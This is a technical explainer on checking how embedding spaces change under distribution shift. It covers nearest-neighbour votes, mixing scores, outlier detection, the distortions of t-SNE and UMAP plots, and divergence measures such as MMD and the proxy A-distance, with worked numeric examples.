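Suppose the source has many points of class A near 0 on a number line and equally many of class B near 4. The target also has equal numbers of each class. In the first case, target A lies near 3 and target B near 7, so the shift has moved both classes by 3. In the second, both target classes lie near 3.

| Check | Case one: A at 3, B at 7 | Case two: both at 3 |
|---|---|---|
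| Source vote | 50% | 50% |
| Target vote | 100% | 50%, which is chance |
| Own-domain share | 100% | 100% |
| Source distance | 1 for A, 3 for B | 1 for both |

A target point at 3 is nearer to source B at 4 than to source A at 0, so the source vote labels it B. In both cases, this is wrong for every A point. The vote labels every B point correctly, because source B is the nearest class whether the point lies at 3 or at 7. The source vote is therefore 50% accurate whether the target classes are intact or completely mixed, and only the target vote distinguishes the two cases.

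The own-domain share does not help here, since every point's nearest neighbours come from its own tight group. The source distance can even be misleading. In case one, the source vote mislabels the A points at distance 1 and correctly labels the B points at distance 3. Plotting the unlabelled target would not help either, because although the two groups at 3 and 7 suggest two classes, each group could contain both.

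Subtracting each domain's mean repairs only case one. The source mean is 2, so the source classes move to −2 and 2. In case one the target mean is 5, so the target classes also move to −2 and 2, and the source vote rises to 100%. In case two the target mean is 3, so both target classes move to 0, where they still coincide and lie on the boundary.

The repair in case one relies on equal class proportions. With 19 target A points for each B point, the target mean becomes (19 × 3 + 7)/20 = 3.2. Re-centring then puts A at −0.2 and B at 3.8, while the source classes remain at −2 and 2. Target A's centre is still on the correct side of the midpoint boundary at 0, but only 0.2 away from it instead of 2. If the A points have a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of them cross the boundary.

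If the source had the same 19-to-1 mix, its classes would also land at −0.2 and 3.8, and the match would be exact. The error arises because label shift moves the target mean even when no embedding moves. How much this matters depends on how large the class differences are relative to the shared offset. When Murphy and colleagues re-centred with images from a single class, the shared offset was evidently larger than the error from the unbalanced mean.

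### How well source and target mix

An own-domain share means little without its expected value under perfect mixing, which depends on the sizes of the domains. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *FiSeR*, a different team from the one that studied feature contamination, derive this value. If a point belongs to a domain with n_s of the n pooled points, then n_s − 1 of the n − 1 other points share its domain. Averaging over all points gives

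T₀ = Σ_s n_s(n_s − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With 900 source points and 100 target points, the overall own-domain share expected under perfect mixing, T₀, is 82%. Zhang and colleagues rescale the observed share T to (T − T₀)/(1 − T₀), which is 0 under perfect mixing and 1 under complete separation, so an observed share of 91% becomes 0.5. Within each domain, the expected share is 90% for source points and 9.9% for target points.

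The same formula measures class separation if class labels replace the domain labels. A high value is then desirable, whereas a high own-domain share indicates a gap between source and target.

Statisticians studied the proportion of nearest-neighbour pairs that belong to the same sample long before deep learning. Schilling proposed a test based on it in 1986, and Henze published related theory in 1988. *A Test for Equality of Distributions in High Dimensions* (2010) explains that if both samples come from one distribution, the probability that a point's nearest neighbour belongs to a given sample is proportional to that sample's size. An unusually large number of same-sample neighbours is therefore evidence that the distributions differ.

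A permutation test shows whether the observed share is unusually high. *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* (2016) describes an efficient version that finds all the neighbours once, then repeatedly shuffles the sample labels. Shuffling doesn't move the points, so their neighbours stay the same. If 1% of the shuffles produce a share at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.01.

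A small p-value shows that the distributions differ, but the difference may be unimportant. With enough data, even a slight change in brightness could produce a small p-value. More sensitive tests also exist. In simulations in two and four dimensions, *A new test for the multivariate two-sample problem* found that the energy test, which uses all the distances between points, did better than the nearest-neighbour test in almost every comparison. Tests that connect the pooled points by a spanning tree follow similar logic to the nearest-neighbour test and had similar power.

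A more serious weakness appears when one domain is more spread out than the other. *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (Chen and Friedman, 2013) reports that the standard test, which counts links between the samples, has little or no power against such a difference in moderate to high dimensions. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbour of an outlying point tends to lie closer to the centre, where the narrower domain has more of its points. Points in the narrower domain then have too many own-domain neighbours, and points in the wider domain have too few. *Cursive* (2026) describes how these two deviations can largely cancel.

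In *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, Chen (2026) derives the size of the effect for round Gaussian clouds. For 5,000 points from each of two clouds in 42 dimensions, one 4% wider than the other, Chen's formulas give an own-domain share of roughly 60% for the narrow cloud and 40% for the wide one, counting only each point's nearest neighbour. The average is 50%, the same as for identical clouds.

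This could matter for shifted embeddings, because Kang and colleagues found that shifted inputs tend to produce shorter vectors, which may make the target embeddings less spread out than the source embeddings. Reporting the share separately for each domain avoids the cancellation. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a test by Mondal and colleagues that does this by subtracting the expected value from each sample's share before combining the results.

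Two scores from single-cell genomics measure mixing one neighbourhood at a time. Researchers in that field record gene activity in individual cells, often in batches from different laboratories, and want to know whether cells from different batches mix after they have corrected for technical differences. Büttner and colleagues introduced kBET, the k-nearest-neighbour batch effect test, in 2019. For each tested cell it computes

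χ² = Σ_b (m_b − k f_b)² / (k f_b),

where m_b is the number of neighbours from batch b and f_b is that batch's share of the whole dataset. A large value means that the neighbourhood differs from the overall mix. The final score is the share of neighbourhoods where the difference is statistically significant.

Korsunsky and colleagues introduced LISI, the local inverse Simpson's index, in the same year. It equals 1/Σ_b p_b², where p_b is the share of neighbours from batch b, with closer neighbours weighted more heavily. LISI can be read as the effective number of batches in a neighbourhood. The scores below are for two batches of equal size and 20 equally weighted neighbours.

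| Neighbours from each batch | χ² | Significant at the 5% level? | LISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | No | 2 |
| 14 and 6 | 3.2 | No | 1.72 |
| 15 and 5 | 5.0 | Yes | 1.60 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | Yes | 1 |

kBET allows for unequal batch sizes through f_b. LISI does not, so its value under perfect mixing falls from 2 to 1.22 if one batch supplies 90% of the cells.

Domains can mix well even when the embedding has lost the classes. For example, an encoder that gave every input the same embedding would mix the domains perfectly but lose all the classes. Single-cell researchers therefore also compute LISI with cell types in place of batches, and the ideal value is then 1. The target vote serves as the same check for a shifted classifier.

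### How far a target point lies from the source

The source distance needs no target dataset, so it can be used to check inputs one by one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used it to detect outliers, which are images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. They scaled all embeddings to length one and measured the distance from each test image to its k-th nearest training image. They flagged an image as an outlier if this distance exceeded a threshold, which they set so that 95% of source images fell below it.

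The first experiments used a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and outliers from five other image collections. The main comparison was with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the classes. The table gives the share of outliers that each method missed.

| Outliers | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis distance |
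|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27.97% | 9.24% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 18.50% | 67.73% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 24.68% | 6.02% |
| Textures | 26.74% | 23.21% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.84% | 83.50% |
| Average | 29.15% | 37.94% |

Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections but failed badly on the other two. It assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, and Sun and colleagues used a statistical test to reject this assumption for their embeddings. The k-NN distance makes no such assumption, which may explain its steadier results.

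In a larger experiment on ImageNet, scaling the embeddings reduced the share of missed outliers by 61 percentage points. Source embeddings tend to be longer than those of outliers, so without scaling, two source images can be far apart only because their vectors are long.

The k-NN method was for a time among the best methods that leave the trained classifier unchanged. *COMBOOD* (2026) cites the OpenOOD benchmark, in which k-NN led this group both on outliers similar to the training data and on very different ones. The paper also reports that its own combined method beats k-NN in most settings.

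Newer tests are less favourable to the k-NN distance. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detection methods on eight image classifiers, again with thresholds that accept 95% of source images. The k-NN distance missed between 75% and 92% of the outliers. It missed more than Mahalanobis++ on all eight classifiers, by 5.9 to 14.5 percentage points, and more than the classifier's top probability on seven of them.

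Mahalanobis++ computes Mahalanobis distance on embeddings scaled to length one. This scaling, which helped k-NN in 2022, also helps Mahalanobis distance, so part of k-NN's original advantage probably came from scaling the embeddings only for k-NN. These outliers are unusually hard to detect, as even the best combination of classifier and method missed 64.4%. But k-NN wasn't the best method on easier outliers either. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used the most accurate classifier, each of 14 older outlier sets had at least one method that missed fewer outliers than k-NN.

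The encoder can matter more than the choice of method. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) used distances to the three nearest source embeddings to find unfamiliar objects in road scenes. Average precision, which is high when unfamiliar pixels rank above familiar ones, was 27.8% with a ResNet-50 encoder and 79.5% with a small vision transformer. A small distance may therefore reflect an unsuitable encoder rather than a familiar input.

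The check also requires the user to keep source embeddings. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out that they can't be reduced to a fixed-size summary such as class means. A random sample may be enough, though. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the check missed 54.7% of outliers with all the training images and 54.3% with 1% of them.

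Most of this evidence concerns objects from new classes. A foggy photograph of a dog may be just as far from the source data and still get the right label, as the B points did in case one. A deployed system can reject inputs beyond the distance threshold, but it will also reject some it would have classified correctly.

### Neighbour votes and linear probes

A linear classifier trained on source data can score poorly on shifted data even when neighbourhoods remain intact. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens in detectors of AI-generated images. They trained detectors on WildFake, a collection of natural and synthetic images, and tested them on Chameleon, a collection of highly realistic ones. They then froze the encoders and fitted a new classifier, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, to ten labelled Chameleon images per class.

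The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random synthetic image above a random natural one, with 50% for guessing.

| Detector | Head trained on WildFake | New classifier, ten Chameleon images per class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 92.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 60.8% | 85.4% |

The embeddings evidently contained far more information about the target classes than the original heads could use, and nearest-neighbour checks suggested the same. For UniFD, a linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings, the source-trained head reached only 62.7% on Chameleon, but the rescaled share of neighbours with the same class was 98%. This matches case one, in which the target arrangement is intact but the source boundary is in the wrong place.

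Across detectors and datasets, the neighbour score correlated at 0.94 with the AUROC of a support vector machine fitted to 20 target images per class. A user could therefore compare encoders by this score before fitting any classifier, though the score still requires target labels.

The comparison slightly exaggerates how badly the heads fail. In the wider tests, Zhang and colleagues used the intermediate layer that scored highest for each detector, so some of the gain may come from skipping damaged later layers rather than from replacing the head.

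The results also don't show that k-NN is better than a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues fitted both to ten target images per class from another collection, AIGIBench, and the linear probe averaged 86.1% over six detectors, compared with 84.1% for k-NN. k-NN did better on ResNet-50 (74.1% to 59.1%), but the linear probe did better on a detector called CNNDetection (90.8% to 71.6%). The original heads did poorly mainly because they were trained on source labels, and linear probes trained on target labels mostly did well.

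On the cuneiform signs, the linear probe scored 43.7% and k-NN with ten neighbours only 16.3%, although both used the same encoder and labelled images. k-NN accuracy can therefore be low even when a linear probe recovers much of the class information. The two probes can even rank encoders differently. Fuller and colleagues trained an encoder that beat their baseline by 4.2 points in a k-NN test on ImageNet but scored lower with a linear probe, at 63.9% against 65.0%.

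A k-NN probe can fail where a linear probe succeeds. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, while an irrelevant coordinate scatters 100 points over a range of 1,000. A point's nearest neighbour is then usually the one closest to it on the irrelevant coordinate, so k-NN does little better than chance. A linear probe can give the irrelevant coordinate a weight of zero and classify every point correctly.

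In the second example, class A forms two groups at 0 and 8, and class B forms one group of the same size at 4. k-NN classifies every point correctly, but a linear classifier can place only one boundary on a line, so it gets at most two of the three groups right. Running both probes takes little compute, and the higher score is the better evidence of what the embedding contains.

### What distorts neighbourhoods

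**The choice of k** depends on the size of the gallery. Sun and colleagues found that k = 1,000 worked best with all of ImageNet's training images, and k = 10 with a 1% sample. For CIFAR-10, they chose k = 50 with the full set, while *MahaVar* (2026) selected k = 3 with a 1% sample. A value of k copied from another paper is therefore of little use without the gallery size. The choice may matter less when neighbours vote on a label. Accuracy on the cuneiform signs rose only from 13.7% to 17.0% as k went from 1 to 20, and the specialised encoder stayed 8 to 9 points ahead of a general one across that range.

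**Class imbalance** makes a large k unreliable. Suppose case one had 190 target A points at 3 and 10 target B points at 7. With k = 21, each B point would get nine votes from the other B points and 12 from A points, so the target vote would mislabel every B point even though the classes are perfectly separate. Accuracy would be 95%, the same as in case two, where the classes have mixed and nearly every vote goes to A. Balanced accuracy reveals the errors on B points in both cases, but reducing k to 5 restores a perfect score only in case one.

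Rare classes also affect the source distance. If a source class has 20 images and k is 50, the 50th neighbour must come from another class, so even ordinary members of the rare class can look unfamiliar. *MM++* (2026) tested outlier detection with an imbalanced version of ImageNet as the source. The k-NN distance gave average AUROCs of about 68%, 51% and 59% on three encoders, where 50% is chance. These averages don't separate the effect of imbalance from the effects of the encoders and outlier sets.

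**The distance measure** affects how much each coordinate counts. Euclidean distance gives most influence to coordinates with a wide range, so *A Test for Equality of Distributions in High Dimensions* standardises each coordinate using the pooled data. Scaling vectors to length one can't remove a dominant coordinate, and it hides any shift that only shortens vectors. If a conclusion changes between scaled and unscaled embeddings, it probably concerns vector length more than the arrangement of the classes.

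**Hubs** are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović documented them in high-dimensional data in 2010, and Chen's analysis helps explain why they arise. For 10,000 points from a round Gaussian cloud in 42 dimensions, the formulas imply that a point's nearest neighbour is still about 61% as far away as a typical point. The neighbour's squared distance from the centre is about 75% of the typical value, so points near the centre are nearest neighbours disproportionately often.

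A single mislabelled hub can distort many votes. Hubs also make the difference between the two domains' own-domain counts more variable, so a real difference in spread is harder to detect. *Mitigating dimensionality effects with robust graph constructions for testing* (2023) notes that even tests designed for high dimensions have this weakness because they use the k-NN graph, and proposes more robust graphs. Real embeddings are not spherical Gaussians, so the size of the problem varies. Counting how often each point serves as a neighbour, then repeating the vote without the most frequent neighbours, would show whether a result depends on hubs.

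**Near-duplicates** inflate both votes. Suppose a target dataset contains ten almost identical scans of each patient and k is 5. All five neighbours of a scan may then come from the same patient, and the target vote will be close to 100% even if the encoder records nothing about the disease. Niaz and colleagues guarded against this by placing all signs from one clay tablet in the same split. They also compared their pre-training images with an external test collection and removed 963 overlapping crops. For a vote within a single dataset, the equivalent precaution is to exclude neighbours from the same patient, tablet or video.

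A confounder can determine which neighbours are nearest even when there are no duplicates. Suppose an embedding's first coordinate is 1 for healthy patients and −1 for sick ones, and its second is 5 for the new scanner and −5 for the old one. The gallery contains healthy and sick patients from the old scanner but only sick patients from the new one. A healthy patient on the new scanner, at (1, 5), is 2 away from the sick patients at (−1, 5) and 10 away from the healthy ones at (1, −5). k-NN therefore predicts "sick", even though the health coordinate is correct.

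If the gallery contains only patients from the old scanner, the same person is 10 away from the healthy patients and about 10.2 from the sick ones, so k-NN correctly predicts healthy. Adding labelled target data makes the prediction worse because scanner and disease coincide in the new labels.

The same problem can inflate a target vote. Zhang and colleagues found that AIGIBench's natural images, which come from three origins, form three clusters, while its synthetic images group by the program that generated them. A high share of same-class neighbours could partly reflect shared origins, and might not carry over to a new camera or generator. Taking neighbours only from other origins gives a stricter test. Auditors of medical image models, where the hospital is often the confounder, have developed scores for this kind of problem, such as the Robustness Index and CRoMa.

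## How is the gap between source and target seen and measured?

Researchers often plot the gap between source and target before they measure it. They reduce the embeddings of both domains to two dimensions and colour each point by domain. The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, work from nearest neighbours, so their plots reflect much the same neighbourhoods that a k-NN check examines. Neither preserves distances, so a wide gap in the plot can correspond to a tiny one in the embedding space.

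### How t-SNE arranges points

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure for n embeddings x₁, …, x_n:

1. Turn the distances from each point i into neighbour probabilities,
p_{j|i} = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).
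2. Choose σ_i for each point so that the entropy of its probabilities equals log₂ of the perplexity, a number set by the user. Perplexity acts as an effective number of neighbours: probabilities spread evenly over 30 points have a perplexity of 30.
3. Combine the two directions into p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n.
4. Give each point a position y_i in the plane and compute the similarities there,
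q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.
5. Move the positions by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij), which is zero when the two sets of similarities match.

The method uses a different formula in the plane than in the embedding space because the plane has too little room for all the points that are moderately far apart. The plane's formula, 1/(1 + d²), has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly with distance. With σ = 1, two embeddings at distance 3 have a Gaussian weight of 0.011 before normalisation, and their points in the plane must be 9.4 apart to have the same weight. For two embeddings at distance 0.5, the points need to be only 0.36 apart. The method therefore tends to tighten groups and widen the spaces between them.

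### UMAP

UMAP follows a similar plan but builds an explicit graph. According to the paper that introduced it, *UMAP* (2018), the algorithm links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight

exp(−max(0, d − ρ_i) / σ_i),

where d is the length of the link, ρ_i is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, and σ_i makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. It then lays out the graph in the plane by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen points apart.

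Two settings, k and min-dist, strongly affect the picture. A small k tends to break the data into many separate pieces. Min-dist controls how tightly points may pack in the plane, so the user partly chooses how compact a cluster looks.

### Why gaps and cluster sizes mislead

Both methods rescale distances around each point, which removes differences in spread. If every distance within a cluster grows tenfold, σ_i grows tenfold too, and the neighbour probabilities within the cluster stay the same. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this loss of density information among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP, along with exaggerated differences between clusters. A plot could therefore fail to show the shrinking of shifted vectors that Kang and colleagues measured.

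The width of a gap is no more reliable. Bergam and colleagues show that t-SNE ignores any constant C added to all the squared distances, because

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²),

and the first factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Imagine that any two embeddings from the same domain are 1 apart and any two from different domains are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives distances of 10.05 and 10.44. The domains are now barely separate, but t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible plots as before.

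The silhouette score shows how much has changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.04 in this example. For each point it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the point's own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered t-SNE plot can come from data whose silhouette score is as close to zero as one likes.

They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor data were much closer together. Before running t-SNE, many users reduce their data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. This breaks the exact equality, but in simulations, datasets with very different degrees of separation still gave similar plots.

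The impostor keeps every distance in the same rank order, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. The plot shows the correct neighbours and misrepresents only how far apart the groups are. An own-domain share depends on the same rank order, so it would not expose the impostor either. Measuring the size of a gap requires the distances themselves.

Plots can also be unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got strikingly different plots. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal. In another test, they drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, an extreme case of a hub, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot.

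t-SNE can also hide a real gap. Each point's neighbour probabilities sum to 1 however remote the point is, so t-SNE pulls even a distant outlier towards other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset, no finished t-SNE plot can isolate a point by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. In practice, t-SNE seldom showed a separation above 0.2 times that diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, it mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Target embeddings that appear to overlap with the source in a t-SNE plot may therefore lie far from it.

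UMAP shares some of these faults. It produced similar plots of the blood cells and their impostor, and it was just as unstable for points at nearly equal distances, though a single added point disrupted it less. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP drastically separates handwritten 4s and 7s from 1s, although many of these digits are easy to confuse. That paper proposes a rival method and judges closeness by its own measure, so its comparison is not neutral. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that one class can split another in one UMAP plot but not in a second plot made with the same default settings.

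Critics have even called such plots of single-cell data "specious". Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this judgement rests on unsuitable measures of quality. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but find that the plots can preserve neighbourhoods and classes. This is consistent with the impostor result. A plot can suggest that source and target have different neighbours, but it can't show how large the difference is.

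### Reading a plot of source and target

In a typical example, *Associative Domain Adaptation* (Haeusser, Frerix and colleagues, 2017), a small network was trained on synthetic images of digits and applied to photographs of house numbers, using no target labels. A t-SNE plot of 1,000 test images from each domain, with a perplexity of 35, shows the source digits in clusters. The target digits are more scattered and do not form a separate cluster.

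They compared this "source-only" network with two others trained to bring the domains together. The first minimised maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions explained below. In its plot, source and target lie in similar places, but the digit classes are harder to make out. The second used their own associative method, which also uses the source labels, and its plot shows clusters containing both domains with visible gaps between classes.

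Haeusser and colleagues warn that t-SNE relies on a random optimisation and on settings such as perplexity, and they interpret the plots only qualitatively. Their results justify this caution, because the target can look diffuse even when the network classifies most of it correctly. They describe the target as diffuse in the source-only plots for all four pairs of datasets, but the target error of these networks ranged from 4.6% for traffic signs to 36.0%.

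Other plots show source and target as separate clusters, such as one cluster per hospital in a set of medical images. This often means that the encoder records where its inputs came from. As with a high own-domain share, the target classes may be either intact or mixed. If labels exist, colouring the target points by class helps show which.

A gap in the plot worth reporting should also appear in the full embedding space. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a check that compares each point's neighbours in the plot with its neighbours before the reduction, and flags points with little agreement as dubious. Repeating the plot with other seeds and perplexities reveals patterns that appear only in a single run. The own-domain share and its permutation test then show whether the domains have different neighbours, and the measures below give the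 size of the difference.

### Training a domain classifier

A simple way to compare two sets of embeddings is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The theory behind this uses the H-divergence, which Ben-David and colleagues used to bound target error. For a family H of classifiers that output 1 for "target" and 0 for "source", it is

d_H(S, T) = 2 max_{h ∈ H} | Pr_T[h(z) = 1] − Pr_S[h(z) = 1] |.

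Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. The value is 0 if every classifier in the family responds the same way to both domains, and 2 if one classifier separates them perfectly.

Nobody can try every classifier, so researchers train one and use its error ε on held-out embeddings. The resulting estimate is the proxy A-distance,

d_A = 2(1 − 2ε).

For example, a domain classifier might label 92% of target embeddings and 18% of source embeddings as "target". The difference is 0.74, and doubling it gives a distance of 1.48. The error rates are 8% and 18%, so with equal numbers from each domain ε is 13%, and the second formula also gives 2(1 − 0.26) = 1.48. A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 50% and a distance of 0.

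The two domains must have equal weight in the classifier's error. With 900 source and 100 target embeddings, a classifier that labels every embedding "source" has an error of only 10%, so the formula gives a distance of 1.6 even though the classifier has learned nothing. Averaging the error rates of the two domains fixes this. The error should also be measured on held-out data, since a classifier with many inputs can memorise its training examples.

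The measured distance depends on the family of classifiers. A linear classifier can fail to separate the source from a target that surrounds it, while a more flexible one would succeed. The distance also reaches its maximum of 2 once the classifier makes no errors, whether the domains nearly touch or lie far apart.

### Comparing the distributions directly

**Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, compares similarities within each domain with similarities between them. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. If s and s′ are random source embeddings and t and t′ are random target embeddings,

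MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)],

where E is an average over random draws. If source and target have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. Haeusser and colleagues describe the same quantity as the distance between the two distributions' averages in a space defined by the kernel.

MMD often uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2w²), whose width w the user must set. If w is far too small, almost every pair has a similarity near 0, and if it is far too large, almost every pair has a similarity near 1. MMD is close to 0 in both cases. Haeusser and colleagues count the need for such choices among MMD's drawbacks. The energy distance has no width to set because its kernel is −‖a − b‖.

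**Differences in means and covariances** are easier to compute. The first is ‖μ_S − μ_T‖, the distance between the average source and target embeddings, which measures the shared offset that NEO subtracts. The second is ‖C_S − C_T‖_F, the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, which describe how the embedding coordinates vary together. CORAL (correlation alignment) reduces this difference.

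*Domain Adaptation for Time-Series Classification to Mitigate Covariate Shift* (Ott, Rügamer and colleagues, 2022) places both within a larger family of methods that match successive moments of two distributions. Matching third and higher moments makes training slow, but matching only the first two can miss large differences. For example, a source with half its points at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, which has most of its points in between.

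**Wasserstein distance** is the smallest cost of moving one distribution onto the other. A transport plan α specifies how much probability to move from each source embedding to each target embedding. Ott and colleagues define the distance of order p as

W_p = ( inf_α ∫ d(s, t)^p dα(s, t) )^{1/p},

where d(s, t) is the distance between two embeddings and the infimum is taken over all plans that turn the source into the target. If a shift moves every embedding by the same vector, W_p equals the length of that vector. Unlike the proxy A-distance, it continues to grow after the domains have separated completely.

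### Counting edges in a spanning tree

Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, study a measure also known as the Henze–Penrose divergence. For two densities f and g that make up shares p and q = 1 − p of the data, it is

D_p(f, g) = (1 / 4pq) [ ∫ (pf − qg)² / (pf + qg) dz − (p − q)² ].

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The advantage of this formula is that nobody needs to estimate f or g. One can pool the N_S source and N_T target embeddings and join them by a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. If C of the links join a source point to a target point, the estimate is

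D ≈ 1 − C(N_S + N_T) / (2 N_S N_T).

With 100 points from each domain and 20 cross-domain links, D is about 1 − 20 × 200 / 20,000 = 0.8. Well-mixed domains would have about 100 such links, so D would be near 0.

For domains of equal size, Berisha and colleagues prove that the error of the best possible domain classifier lies between (1 − √D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. If D is 0.8, the error is between 5.3% and 10%, and the proxy A-distance is between 1.6 and 1.79. The tree can be used to estimate this range without training a classifier, but the estimate is guaranteed to be right only in the limit of unlimited data. In moderate to high dimensions, it probably shares the weakness of other edge counts when one domain is more spread out than the other.

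The same measure can compare classes, where a high value is desirable. Berisha and colleagues combined the two uses to choose features for detecting dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by neurological damage. They penalised features that separated healthy from dysarthric speech poorly in the source or that differed between source and target. They trained classifiers on patients with one underlying disease and tested them on patients with another. Their 20 chosen features gave higher accuracy than three alternatives in 8 of 12 combinations of training and test disease. When they trained on ataxic patients and tested on patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, accuracy was 76%, compared with 57% for a method that ignored the difference between source and target.

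### The same measures with and without class separation

These measures give little information about class separation, as the earlier example of points on a line shows. The source classes are at 0 and 4. The target classes are at 3 and 7 in case one and both at 3 in case two. The table assumes tight groups and equal class proportions.

| Measure | Case one: classes separate | Case two: classes mixed |
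|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance, linear classifier | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy A-distance, flexible classifier | 2 | 2 |
| Difference in means | 3 | 1 |
| Difference in variances | 0 | 4 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel with w = 2 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Wasserstein distance W₁ | 3 | 2 |
| Henze–Penrose divergence | about 1 | about 1 |

The difference in means and the Wasserstein distance are larger in case one, where subtracting a constant fully repairs the damage. Only the difference in variances is larger in case two, and it doesn't prove that the classes have mixed, because target classes at 2.5 and 3.5 would give a difference of 3.75 and still be perfectly separate.

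None of these measures uses class labels, so exchanging the labels of half the target points would change the accuracy of any classifier but no number in the table. With target labels, the Henze–Penrose divergence between target A and target B would be about 1 in case one and about 0 in case two, which distinguishes the two cases as clearly as the target vote does.

### Which measures predict lost accuracy?

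A measure that cannot identify the kind of damage might still predict how large the damage is, if large gaps usually accompany large losses. Haeusser and colleagues tested this for MMD. The table gives the MMD between source and target embeddings, and then the target error, for the three kinds of training described above.

| Source and target | Source only | Associative method | Trained to minimise MMD |
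|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to the same on coloured backgrounds | 0.123 (36.0%) | 0.050 (10.5%) | 0.023 (22.9%) |
| Synthetic digits to house numbers | 0.101 (15.7%) | 0.042 (8.1%) | 0.017 (19.3%) |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 0.074 (30.7%) | 0.211 (2.4%) | 0.040 (34.1%) |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 0.047 (4.6%) | 0.046 (2.3%) | 0.015 (12.9%) |

Networks trained to minimise MMD always had the lowest MMD but never the lowest error. For traffic signs, this training cut MMD by more than two thirds but more than doubled the error. In the third row, the network with by far the largest MMD had the lowest error. Haeusser and colleagues suggest that minimising MMD aligns the domains without regard to class, so it can bring target 3s close to source 8s. Their main comparison lists slightly different errors for some of the MMD-trained networks, but the pattern is the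 same.

The source-only column is less discouraging. These four networks were not trained to reduce the gap, and among them a larger MMD mostly went with a larger error (rank correlation 0.8). This is weak evidence, because four random pairs would give a correlation at least this high one time in six. But it does suggest one reason for the failure in the other columns: a distance may stop being informative once training has minimised it.

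In *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*, Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues (2022) ask whether tests on full embeddings detect the shifts that matter. In one test, they repeatedly draw two samples from the source and compute the distance between them, usually the energy distance. They then do the same with one sample from the source and one from the target. If the second set of distances differs significantly from the first, they report a shift.

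Another test allows the target to differ from the source up to a threshold. To set the threshold, it adds increasing noise to the source embeddings until too few of each point's nearest neighbours remain the same, for example fewer than 80%. The threshold is the distance between the original embeddings and the noisiest acceptable version. This links it to something the user cares about, such as search quality.

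Betthauser and colleagues tried these tests on datasets of handwritten digits, tissue images, online comments, molecules and satellite images. The tests were generally more likely to detect a shift when the model lost more performance. But with larger samples, they also detected very small shifts in the digits. A detected shift is therefore a reason to collect some target labels, but it doesn't show how much performance the model has lost.

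The strongest reported correlation comes from Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TABMF*. Their encoder maps a whole labelled table, rather than a single row, to one vector. They take a network trained to predict labels in tables and train it further on synthetic datasets, so that two random samples of the same dataset get similar vectors and different datasets get dissimilar ones.

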